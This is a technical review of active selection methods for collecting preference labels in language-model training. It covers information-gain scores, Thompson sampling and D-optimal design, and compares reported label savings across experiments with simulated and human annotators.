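# How much active selection of comparisons saves in preference data collection for language models

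## How comparisons are chosen and how their information is estimated

Developers usually refine a pretrained large language model by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each judgement is called a preference label, and it can also come from a stand-in for a person, such as another language model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. Active selection is a way to reduce this work. It uses a computed score to choose which prompts or response pairs go to the annotators, in the hope that the resulting labels teach more than the same number of labels drawn at random.

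Researchers disagree about how much active selection saves. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional method that used 200,000, while Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no advantage over random selection. The saving can be measured by the label ratio, which is the number of labels random selection needs to reach a given performance divided by the number the selection rule needs, so a ratio of 1 means no saving and a ratio of 10 means 90% fewer labels. Random selection here means drawing uniformly from the same candidates available to the rule, because a rule given better candidates could need fewer labels without choosing well.

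### From preference labels to a trained model

Most training on preference labels rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

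Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a lead of 4.6 gives about 0.99. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so labels can only provide information about relative quality.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to use this formula, which is to fit a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small "head" that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means maximizing the sum of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. When the head is linear, this is logistic regression on the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses.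 Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same penalized objective. The language model that maximizes that objective has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

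$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

with $\pi$ for the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting one. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is an implicit reward, which anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities, and developers fit it to the labels with the same logistic loss. An ordinary DPO run thus yields a reward difference for any pair at no extra cost. But it yields only one estimate of that difference, with no second estimate to compare it with, and this limits what a selection rule built on DPO can measure.

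### One round of selection

In the system of Asghari and colleagues, each round starts with a batch of 64 prompts. The algorithm samples sixteen responses to each prompt from the current version of the language model, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt. It scores every pair using a formula called an acquisition function and keeps the highest-scoring pair for each prompt. A simulated annotator then labels those 64 pairs. The algorithm uses the labels to update the reward model and the reward model to update the language model, and the next round starts from both updated models. Random selection differs only in that it draws each pair without looking at the scores.

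Other systems follow the same outline but differ in ways that affect what a rule can achieve. Asghari and colleagues use every prompt and choose only among its responses. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also choose among prompts, so many prompts never reach an annotator. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, draw 500 prompts each round with ten ready-made responses per prompt, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and let each rule choose from a random 20,000 of them. After each batch, some systems adjust their models a little, whereas Muldrew and colleagues retrain the starting model on all the labels gathered so far. They accept the extra computing because they assume that labels cost more than training.

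Nearly all of these rules are greedy, meaning that they score how informative the next label or batch would be and do not plan a whole sequence of questions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) notes that finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, and that theory shows greedy selection can come close to the best.

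### Expected information gain

To say how much a label would teach, one needs a measure of ignorance. Bayesian statistics provides it by treating the reward model's parameters $\theta$ as unknown and assigning them a probability distribution, the posterior, which narrows as labels arrive. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a choice between two responses with probability $p$ for the first, the entropy in bits is

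$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It equals 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain.

The expected information gain of a comparison is the current entropy of the posterior minus its average entropy after the comparison is labeled. The average is over the two possible answers, weighted by their current probabilities. This definition can't be applied directly to a large model, because the posterior covers billions of parameters and nobody can compute its entropy. Even if they could, they would have to refit the posterior for each possible answer to each candidate comparison, which means 40,000 refits for 20,000 candidate pairs before collecting the first label.

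Houlsby and colleagues found a way round the second obstacle. Information gain is symmetric: what the label reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters reveal about the label. One can therefore compute the same quantity from the predicted answers alone:

$$\text{gain} = h\big(\text{average of } p_\theta\big) - \text{average of } h(p_\theta)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of preferring the first response under parameters $\theta$, and both averages are over the posterior. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, called the predictive entropy. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. Their difference is large when each plausible setting of the parameters makes a confident prediction but these predictions conflict, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). The difference can be computed from the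 current posterior, without refitting the model on hypothetical labels.

The current posterior still can't be computed exactly, so researchers approximate it with an ensemble of reward models, or of heads on one model, each fitted to the labels in a slightly different way. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) treats the $K$ members of the ensemble as equally likely settings of the parameters, so both averages in the formula become plain means over $K$ numbers.

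The quality of the substitute depends on whether the ensemble's members differ where the data leave room for doubt. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned whole networks, gave each a different random final layer, and for each member randomly dropped half of the comparisons and doubled the weight of the rest. They still suspected that the members were too similar, since all had started from a single pretrained model. Later designs need less computation. Melo and colleagues freeze the language model and train small networks on its output. Asghari and colleagues put 100 heads on a shared model, which adds less than five per cent to its parameters, and combine each head with a randomly initialized network that stays fixed during training, so that the heads keep some variety. Without such variety, all members can make the same prediction about a pair that the data barely cover. The formula then returns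 zero gain even though the pair's label would be informative, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

### A worked example

If all four members of an ensemble give each response in a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred, the average prediction is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the information gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. A label would not show which member predicts better, because they all make the same prediction. This kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from disagreement or inconsistency among annotators.

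If the members instead assign 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 to another pair, the average is again 0.5 and the predictive entropy is again 1 bit. But each member's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the information gain is about 0.53 bits. Half of the ensemble is badly wrong about this pair, and a label is evidence about which half. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more labels can remove it.

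It helps to add a pair to which all four members assign 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2, and 0.1 to −2.2, so the quantities behind the scores in the literature follow directly:

| | Coin-toss pair | Disputed pair | One-sided pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
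| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Average entropy of members (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Variance of choice probability | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Reward margin (from mean rewards) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

### Scores that approximate information gain

BALD with an ensemble directly approximates the information in a comparison. Because it scores one comparison at a time, the top of the ranking can fill up with near-copies of one informative question, which is a problem when annotators work through hundreds of pairs between updates. BatchBALD, a later extension, scores the information in a whole batch jointly but needs much more computation. BAL-PM, a score from Melo and colleagues, needs less computation than BatchBALD. It adds to the BALD term a second term that favours prompts whose internal representations in the language model are far from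 those of prompts already chosen. This second term needs no preference labels and does not measure uncertainty about the reward.

Asghari and colleagues score pairs by the variance of the choice probability, which they describe as a measure of information gain. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had earlier called the same rule infomax. The description is fair because, when members differ only moderately, the gain in bits is close to the variance divided by $2\ln 2 \cdot \bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. For the disputed pair, this approximation gives 0.46 bits, and the exact gain is 0.53. Because the divisor depends on $\bar p$, however, the two scores can rank pairs differently. Members at 0.35, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.65 have a variance of 0.0225 and a gain of 0.07 bits; members at 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30 have a smaller variance,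 0.0147, but a larger gain, 0.11 bits. Compared with variance, information gain tends to rank lopsided pairs with a single dissenting member higher relative to evenly balanced pairs. Melo and colleagues treat the score that Gleave and Irving used as equivalent to BALD, but it was this variance, which is closely related to BALD.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the variance with a prompt that asked whether the sentiment of a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. Among sixteen responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between them would carry almost no information about what annotators value. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

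D-optimal design reaches a similar place from classical statistics and needs no ensemble. It assumes that the reward is linear in a vector of features, which in practice Shen and colleagues take from the last hidden layer of the reward model. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. One comparison then contributes

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information matrix, which records how tightly the data pin down the parameters in each direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the outcome is open, and $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ is large when the responses differ a great deal in their features. A D-optimal rule chooses the batch that maximizes the determinant of the summed matrix, and so shrinks the volume of uncertainty about the parameters. Since a second copy of the same $\Delta$ stretches only one axis of that volume, the rule discourages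 duplicates without any added term for variety.

Shen and colleagues explain the connection with BALD. If the posterior is Gaussian, its entropy depends only on the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, so maximizing the determinant of the information matrix minimizes posterior entropy. A single extra comparison raises the log-determinant by $\ln(1 + p(1-p)\,v)$, where $v$ is the current variance of the reward difference. This increase grows with disagreement about the rewards and with uncertainty about the outcome, much like the score from the ensemble formula. The equivalence holds for the version of the rule that includes earlier labels in the matrix. The plain version uses only the current batch, so it can select comparisons in directions that past labels have already covered. Both versions also depend on the last layer's features being good, because they ignore uncertainty in the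 layers below.

### Scores that share only the vocabulary

Predictive entropy alone is the measure most often mistaken for information gain. Researchers often call selecting by it uncertainty sampling, which for a choice between two responses means picking the pair whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. In the table, the coin-toss pair and the disputed pair get the same top score, though the first would yield no information and the second more than half a bit. Houlsby and colleagues warned that a rule of this type keeps selecting points where the observations themselves are random. Predictive entropy is a sound substitute for information gain only when the answers are about equally random for every candidate pair, because the second term of information gain, which it omits, is then roughly constant.

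Selecting for the average entropy of the members works worse, because BALD subtracts exactly this quantity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that several studies of reward learning select for it even though it measures the randomness of the annotator's answer. In the example, it ranks the coin-toss pair first.

Muldrew and colleagues use "predictive entropy" to mean the entropy of the language model's responses to a prompt, not the entropy of the choice. They estimate it by sampling a few responses and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities. It is high when the model could answer in many ways, so a request for a poem will score higher than a request for a capital city, regardless of how much is known about annotators' preferences. Shen and colleagues nevertheless credit Muldrew and colleagues with the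 entropy of the choice, so readers who meet the term have to check which of the two a study computed.

Muldrew and colleagues combine this response entropy with the reward margin, the absolute difference in predicted reward between the two responses. Their rule ranks prompts by entropy, keeps the top group, generates response pairs for those prompts, and selects the pairs with the largest margin under DPO's implicit reward for labelling. Oh and colleagues test a rule of the same design. Selecting by largest margin reverses the order that information gain would give, because it puts one-sided pairs first, and the gain is zero when the ensemble is unanimous.

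The argument for a margin rule rests on how DPO weights each labelled pair during training, which is by the probability the model had given to the opposite label. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that one response will be preferred and the annotator rejects it, the weight is 0.9 and the model changes a great deal. If the annotator agrees with the model, the weight is only 0.1. An evenly balanced pair has a weight of 0.5 whichever response the annotator prefers. Judged by this weight alone, the one-sided pair is more useful on average only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues make the argument chiefly for early training, when the implicit reward is often wrong. A margin rule therefore relies on the model's errors, but it cannot identify which confident predictions are wrong before the pairs are labelled.

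Thompson sampling uses the same ensemble as BALD, but to select responses that each have some chance of being the best available. In the double version that Dwaracherla and colleagues adopt, the algorithm samples 100 responses to a prompt, picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response to which that member gives the highest reward. It then keeps picking members until one gives its highest reward to a different response, and sends the two responses for comparison. If thirty attempts yield no different response, it draws the second one at random.

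Double Thompson sampling differs from information gain when a prompt has a response that is certainly poor, but the members disagree about how poor. Infomax may select a comparison involving that response, because it may reveal a good deal about the reward. Double Thompson sampling will almost never do so, because no member ranks the response first, and learning how poor it is would not change which response the system ends up giving. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason the two rules behaved differently in their experiments. Gleave and Irving also tested a rule they called Thompson sampling, but it picked a single member and took the comparison with the highest predicted reward under that member, so the two studies do not test the same procedure.

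### Three experimental set-ups

The cheapest way to test a selection rule on real human judgments is to reuse comparisons that people have already labeled. Gleave and Irving did this with comparisons of text summaries from an earlier project, 92,858 of them in the training portion, and Melo and colleagues used the same data. The experimenter hides the labels and reveals each one only when the rule selects its pair from the pool. This tests the rule against real human inconsistency, and the random baseline draws from the same candidates. Researchers can repeat the run without paying for new labels.

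A selection rule can pick only pairs that are already in the pool. Gleave and Irving caution that this may understate the benefit of active selection, since newly generated pairs might be more informative than any in the pool. Experiments also differ in how much of the pool the rule can choose from. Gleave and Irving drew sixteen comparisons at random and took the best of them each time, whereas Melo and colleagues scored the whole pool and took 320 pairs a round. Because the responses came from other models, such an experiment measures how well a reward model predicts held-out labels, not whether a language model trained on that reward gives better answers.

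In some experiments, the current version of the model generates the candidate responses (on-policy responses), so the pairs change as the model does. Recorded datasets have no labels for these new responses, and Muldrew and colleagues judged human annotators impractical for the many repeated runs that a fair test needs, so they used GPT-4 as the annotator. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead simulated an annotator with a reward model much larger than the one being trained. They fitted it to human comparisons, on which it reached about 75 per cent accuracy, and drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Because of this randomness, the simulated annotator gives the same answer when shown the same pair twice with a probability of only about 0.62 on average.

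With a simulated annotator, a researcher can run hundreds of thousands of comparisons and measure the finished model by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed baseline. It is less certain how well the results apply to human labels. An annotator that draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula satisfies exactly the assumption that the learner makes about it, and people may not. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues use the same simulator to supply the labels and judge the responses, so a high win rate shows that the system has learned the simulator's preferences quickly. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their simulator, like people, is far more complex than the model being trained. That is reasonable, but people might differ from a reward model in ways other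 than complexity. Shen and colleagues use a design between the two, with responses generated in advance and labels from publicly available reward models.

Subset selection starts from a dataset in which every pair is already labelled and finds the smallest part of it that will train an equally good model. This can save computing time or remove bad data, but it is not evidence of a saving in labels, because someone has paid for all of them. The experiment can look just like one with a fixed pool, and the two may even use the same file. The difference is whether the selection rule has access to a pair's label before choosing it. Houlsby and colleagues identified this difference when comparing BALD with the informative vector machine, an older method designed to thin out a dataset, which has access to each label before deciding whether to include the example. A rule with such access can drop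 pairs whose labels look like mistakes, or keep those that contradict the current model, which is impossible for a rule that must buy its labels. Readers can tell which kind of experiment a study ran by checking whether its rule could have made the same choices before anyone had paid an annotator.

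## The case that active selection saves ten times the labels or more

The largest reported savings come from experiments in which a rule selects pairs of freshly generated responses and a simulated annotator labels them. A group at Google DeepMind ran the two best-known experiments of this type, in 2024 and 2026, and reported savings of about tenfold in both.

A saving of that size is possible in principle because random comparisons can provide very little information. A label provides at most one bit, which limits how much any selection rule can gain from a single comparison. But it provides almost nothing when two responses from the same language model are near-copies or one is plainly better, as may happen with random pairs. Even among disputed pairs, the earlier examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.53 bits. If random selection mostly returned mildly disputed pairs, a rule that kept finding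 strongly disputed ones could save most of the labels, provided that the extra information helped the system give better responses, which experiments would have to test.

### Selecting labels for a fixed language model

In the 2024 experiment, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the reward model and never updated the language model, a small Google model called Gemini Nano. To answer a prompt, the finished system generated 100 responses with Gemini Nano and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers used this "best-of-100" procedure instead of reinforcement learning, whose results depend on many settings that have to be tuned by hand.

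Each round began with 32 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help. The selection rule picked one pair of responses per prompt, and the simulated annotator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro, labelled the pairs. The system then updated its own reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's last layer. The ensemble had ten such networks. The win rate was the simulated annotator's probability of preferring the system's response to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano, averaged over 2,048 new prompts and five repeated runs.

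Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a pair:

- Passive exploration took two responses straight from Gemini Nano. This amounts to random selection, because the other rules' 100 candidates came from the same model.
- Boltzmann exploration used a single reward estimate with no measure of uncertainty. It drew two of the 100 candidates with probabilities proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where a low temperature $\tau$ strongly favours high rewards.
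- Infomax took the pair whose choice probability varied most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling took two responses that different ensemble members ranked first.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues thought the ratio between the two label counts was still growing as more labels were collected, though they called the plots inconclusive. They argued that judging an idea is easier than having it, so enough human judgements could lead a model to responses that no person would have written. They thought a tenfold saving in labels might bring that forward by decades.

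The other rules help explain where the gain came from. Boltzmann exploration worked best at low temperatures, when it mostly compared responses with high predicted rewards. Its variants range from random selection to comparing the top two responses, and none came close to double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues concluded that the remaining gain came from the ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

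An ensemble might also do better because it predicts preferences more accurately. To test this, they trained a single network and an ensemble on 40,000 labels each. The two predicted individual comparisons about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at joint predictions, which assign a probability to several labels at once. Suppose the ensemble's members assign 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 to a pair. Each member then gives a probability of 0.82 that two labels of that pair agree, and so does the ensemble as a whole. A single network that assigns 0.5 to the pair gives a probability of only 0.5 that they agree. Unlike the single network, the ensemble can therefore represent that one label would remove much of the uncertainty about the pair. Its advantage probably came from choosing which labels to collect.

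For one prompt, the simulator preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time, a slight lead that a learner can easily get wrong. The ensemble's prediction for A dipped below one half at some points during training, but the upper end of its confidence interval stayed above one half, so the ensemble still allowed that A might be preferred, and its prediction eventually recovered. Boltzmann exploration, which had no such interval, still favoured B after 40,000 labels.

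Infomax learned very quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, though both used the same ensemble and candidates. The tenfold figure is therefore specific to double Thompson sampling.

Two details of the set-up may have inflated the figure. All four curves flattened, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Where a curve is nearly flat, even a small difference in win rate can correspond to a high label ratio. The system also trained only on its most recent 3,200 labels. Double Thompson sampling reached the comparison point at about 3,000 labels, with nearly all of them still available for training. The passive system had 30,000 and had discarded almost nine-tenths of them, although they had already shaped its parameters. A learner that kept every label might have learned more from randomly chosen comparisons.

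### Training the language model as labels arrive

A system with a fixed language model can only pick from the responses that model already writes, however good its reward model is. Asghari and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers from the 2024 experiment, removed this limit by updating the language model after every batch of labels.

Asghari and colleagues started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. They took prompts on writing, coding, summarization, mathematics, science and other subjects from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for this stage of training. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training prompt gets one label, so a full run consists of 3,125 batches of 64.

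From the sixteen responses to each prompt, the algorithm picks the pair whose choice probability varies most across the 100 ensemble members. To vary the responses, the language model samples each token (a word or part of a word) from the five most probable. The simulated annotator is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Like its 2024 counterpart, it draws each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

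The algorithm uses the labels twice. It first updates the reward model's main estimate, exactly as it would with randomly chosen pairs. It then freezes the shared network and updates the 100 ensemble members one by one. The main estimate is used to train the language model and the ensemble to choose which pairs to label, as *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, The Weekly Salt's newsletter review of the work, points out.

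For each of the 64 prompts, the algorithm then trains the language model on the labelled pair and on the pair of responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It takes another 64 prompts, generates sixteen responses to each, and trains on two pairs per prompt, chosen by predicted reward alone. So the annotator has judged only one in four of the pairs that train the language model, and the reward model supplies the training signal for all of them. This is one way to get a lot out of few labels, but it makes the quality of the reward model very important, because an error in it affects many more pairs than the annotator judged.

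Two responses can agree and still form a high-variance pair. In one example, the prompt asked for the main reason behind a 1933 order on gold, according to an attached article. The highest-variance pair contained two responses with the same conclusion, one supported by a bulleted explanation of the economics and the other by a quotation from the article. Labeling that pair shows which kind of support annotators prefer. The lowest-variance pair contained two almost identical sentences. The ranking can change as labels are collected, because a pair loses its value once earlier labels make the annotator's choice predictable.

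### The affirmative nudge

In earlier online methods, updating the language model continuously makes the win rate rise for a while and then collapse. Developers can go back to a version from before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both reduced performance. They solved the problem with a small change to the rule that updates the language model.

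For a response $Y$ compared with another response $Y'$, the main part of the update is

$$\Big(p(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y \mid X)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes $Y$ more probable, and the bracket sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. $p$ is the reward model's probability that the annotator would prefer $Y$, and $\epsilon$ is the "affirmative nudge", a small positive constant. A further term, omitted here, keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent parameters.

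Suppose that $p$ is 0.7. Without the nudge, the preferred response gets a signal of +0.2. The algorithm also processes the pair in reverse order, which gives the other response −0.2, so the two signals sum to zero. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The model still learns to favour the better response, but the signal encouraging that response is now stronger than the signal discouraging the other.

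Asghari and colleagues show by experiment that the nudge prevents the collapse without a lower learning rate, but they do not derive the effect. A plausible reason is that making a response less probable makes everything else more probable, including text worse than either response in the pair, and many such updates could push a model away from sensible language. A net positive signal keeps some of the probability on responses the model wrote.

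The reward model mattered too. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the language model online directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best result was somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with online training with a reward model.

### What the tenfold figure compares

The headline result, fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000, is a comparison with offline training. This is the conventional form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect all the labels on responses from the starting model before they train anything. Asghari and colleagues also tested two algorithms between these extremes:

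| | Offline | Periodic | Online, random pairs | Online, informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Starting model | Model retrained every 400 batches | Current model | Current model |
| Pair sent for labelling | Two random samples | Two random samples | Random two of sixteen | Highest variance of 120 pairs |
| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs that train the language model | Random | Random | Labelled pair, plus pairs with high and low predicted reward | Labelled pair, plus pairs with high and low predicted reward |
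| Reward model | Single estimate | Single estimate | Single estimate | Single estimate and ensemble |

The tenfold saving compares the first column with the last, and nearly everything differs between them. The informative version gets labels on responses from an improving model, trains on sharper contrasts between good and bad responses, and has the nudge. Only the difference between the last two columns measures selection. If $N$ is the number of labels that each algorithm needs to reach the same win rate, the overall saving is a product:

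$$\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{informative}}} = \frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{online, random}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{online, random}}}{N_{\text{informative}}}$$

The last factor is the saving from selection itself, which can't be worked out from the overall saving alone. Suppose the overall saving is tenfold, from 200,000 labels to 20,000. If online training with random pairs needed 100,000 labels to reach the same win rate, going online would have saved a factor of 2 and selection a factor of 5. If it needed 40,000, going online would have saved a factor of 5 and selection a factor of 2.

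Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four algorithms. Choosing informative pairs gives the highest win rate and offline training the lowest. The other two algorithms do much better than offline training but, as The Weekly Salt notes, do not close the gap. Selection therefore saved some labels beyond those saved by online training, but less than the full factor. The published account gives a figure only for the saving between the highest and lowest curves, not for selection's share of it. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration "each offer enormous gains in data efficiency".

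The periodic version can't fill this gap. It retrains every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so its first update comes after the 20,000-label mark used for the informative version in the headline comparison. Until then, it collects the same data as offline training.

The comparison between the two online versions is a good test of selection. Both draw from sixteen responses by the current model, and both use the nudge and nearly the same updates. The informative version has a slightly larger reward head, with hidden layers instead of a single linear layer, but Asghari and colleagues report that the larger head did not improve the other algorithms. However, the labelled pair also helps to train the language model, and high-variance pairs tend to contain responses that differ in substance. Some of the benefit could therefore come from giving the language model clearer contrasts to learn from,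 apart from what the label reveals about the reward.

Other researchers can't easily verify these results. Asghari and colleagues state that they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce them. The prompts are internal, and they describe the nudge only as a small positive number. They developed all four algorithms by trial and error, which is normal practice, but outsiders can't check whether they developed the baselines as carefully as the winning method. The projected thousandfold gain at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

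The measured result is still impressive. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times on much narrower sets of prompts, while their own prompts span most of what people ask a general assistant to do. They also use a test prompt to illustrate what a better win rate can mean in practice. The task is to find how far a person walked, given that he would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h than at 10 km/h. The model from offline training set up the right equation but solved it incorrectly and answered that none of the four options was correct. The model trained on informative pairs gave the right answer, 50 km. Asghari and colleagues picked this case because it is simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

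### A second group's test of Thompson sampling

Asghari and colleagues did not quantify how active selection compares with online training on random pairs, but that comparison is the main result of an earlier paper, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Active selection reached the same win rates with between a half and a fifth of the labels, a label ratio of 2 to 5. The baseline already had the advantages of online training, so the ratio does not include them.

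Their system, SEA, selects two of twenty responses that the current language model generates for a prompt. It first picks one of twenty ensemble members at random and takes the response that member rates highest, which is probably a good one. To make the comparison informative, it then takes the response whose outcome against the first is most uncertain, measured by the variance of the choice probability.

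Liu and colleagues tested SEA only on summarizing Reddit posts, with a budget of 50,000 labels. They used the open model Pythia at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and three methods of training directly on preferences, including DPO. They ran every experiment three times. They used an openly available reward model with eight billion parameters both to supply the labels and to evaluate the results. The labels always favored the response with the higher score, so most of these experiments contain no annotator noise. SEA beat both offline training and online training with random pairs at every size and with every training method, by the largest margin with DPO.

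They also reproduced two rival methods in the same software, the margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues and XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages the model to explore. The margin rule saved many labels with the smallest model, but its advantage shrank as the models grew, and with the largest it did about as well as random pairs. XPO gave a small improvement with the smallest model and none with the larger ones. All the methods had the same starting models and label budget, so the differences probably come from the methods. However, Liu and colleagues tuned some of SEA's settings themselves, while they ran the rivals with the settings that the original papers recommended.

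The ratio of 2 to 5 also includes the effect of labels that SEA generates itself. After the first 1,000 labels, about three in ten of the pairs that train its language model are labelled by a random ensemble member, so the system gets extra training from each label it collects. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects with the smallest model. Active selection without the generated labels still beat random pairs, and adding those labels improved the system further. Active selection also won when both systems learned a reward model and used it to choose the best of several responses at the end, so that they differed only in how they picked pairs for labelling. These tests show that selection helps by itself, but Liu and colleagues do not give a separate label ratio for it.

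Asghari and colleagues also built a version resembling the 2024 DeepMind system, with a trained ensemble and a fixed language model. It stopped improving once the reward model had converged. This supports their decision to train both, and it suggests that the plateaus in the 2024 experiment came partly from the fixed language model and not only from the small reward model.

The two groups' results conflict on which selection rule works better. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling overtook infomax by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues compared double Thompson sampling with a rule similar to infomax that picks the pair with the most uncertain reward difference, and found that the finished model improved faster under the uncertainty rule. SEA's mixed rule beat both. Liu and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two responses of similarly high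 quality, which explores less and gives methods such as DPO only a weak training signal. Double Thompson sampling did best when they scored the responses shown during training. Those scores matter if the annotators are also the product's users, but showing a poor response to paid annotators does no harm.

A selection rule that works well in one system may work poorly in another, which would reconcile these results. The 2024 system used its reward model to find the best of 100 responses from a fixed model, so it gained most from telling the top candidates apart. In SEA, the labelled pairs train the language model itself, and a pair of equally good responses gives it little to learn from. Asghari and colleagues, who also train the language model, select by variance, the rule that did worse in their group's earlier experiment.

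Liu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with the language model GPT-4o mini as the annotator instead, because its answers can vary as people's do. The results fluctuated more, and the two rival methods swapped ranks. The margin rule improved quickly at first but then fell behind random pairs, while XPO finished ahead of random pairs. SEA again needed the fewest labels and reached the highest win rate.

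## The case that savings are moderate and depend on covering varied prompts

The experiments with tenfold savings used simulated annotators and freshly generated responses. Other researchers train reward models on fixed pools of comparisons, in several cases with real human labels. The best-measured savings from these fixed pools are smaller, between one third and two thirds of the labels, and selecting comparisons only for information gain may save none. The selection rules that do save labels also spread the selected comparisons over varied prompts or responses.

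### An ensemble that did no better than chance

Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a 417-million-parameter model on up to 4,096 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with five random seeds. They tried three ways of selecting comparisons: choosing the pair whose predicted probability was nearest to 0.5, choosing the pair whose choice probability varied most across the ensemble, and using their version of Thompson sampling. None did significantly better than random selection on either other Reddit summaries or summaries of news articles. This surprised them because earlier research on simulated robots and Atari games had found that a similar ensemble rule helped in about three-quarters of the tasks.

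To find the cause, they had to know how wrong the ensemble was about each pair, which can't be measured from a single human label. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full human dataset, drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, and fitted ensembles to those labels. They defined the ensemble's error on each pair as the divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, then compared that error with the variance among the ensemble's members. Variance predicted error only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and at best 0.36, for 42 members.

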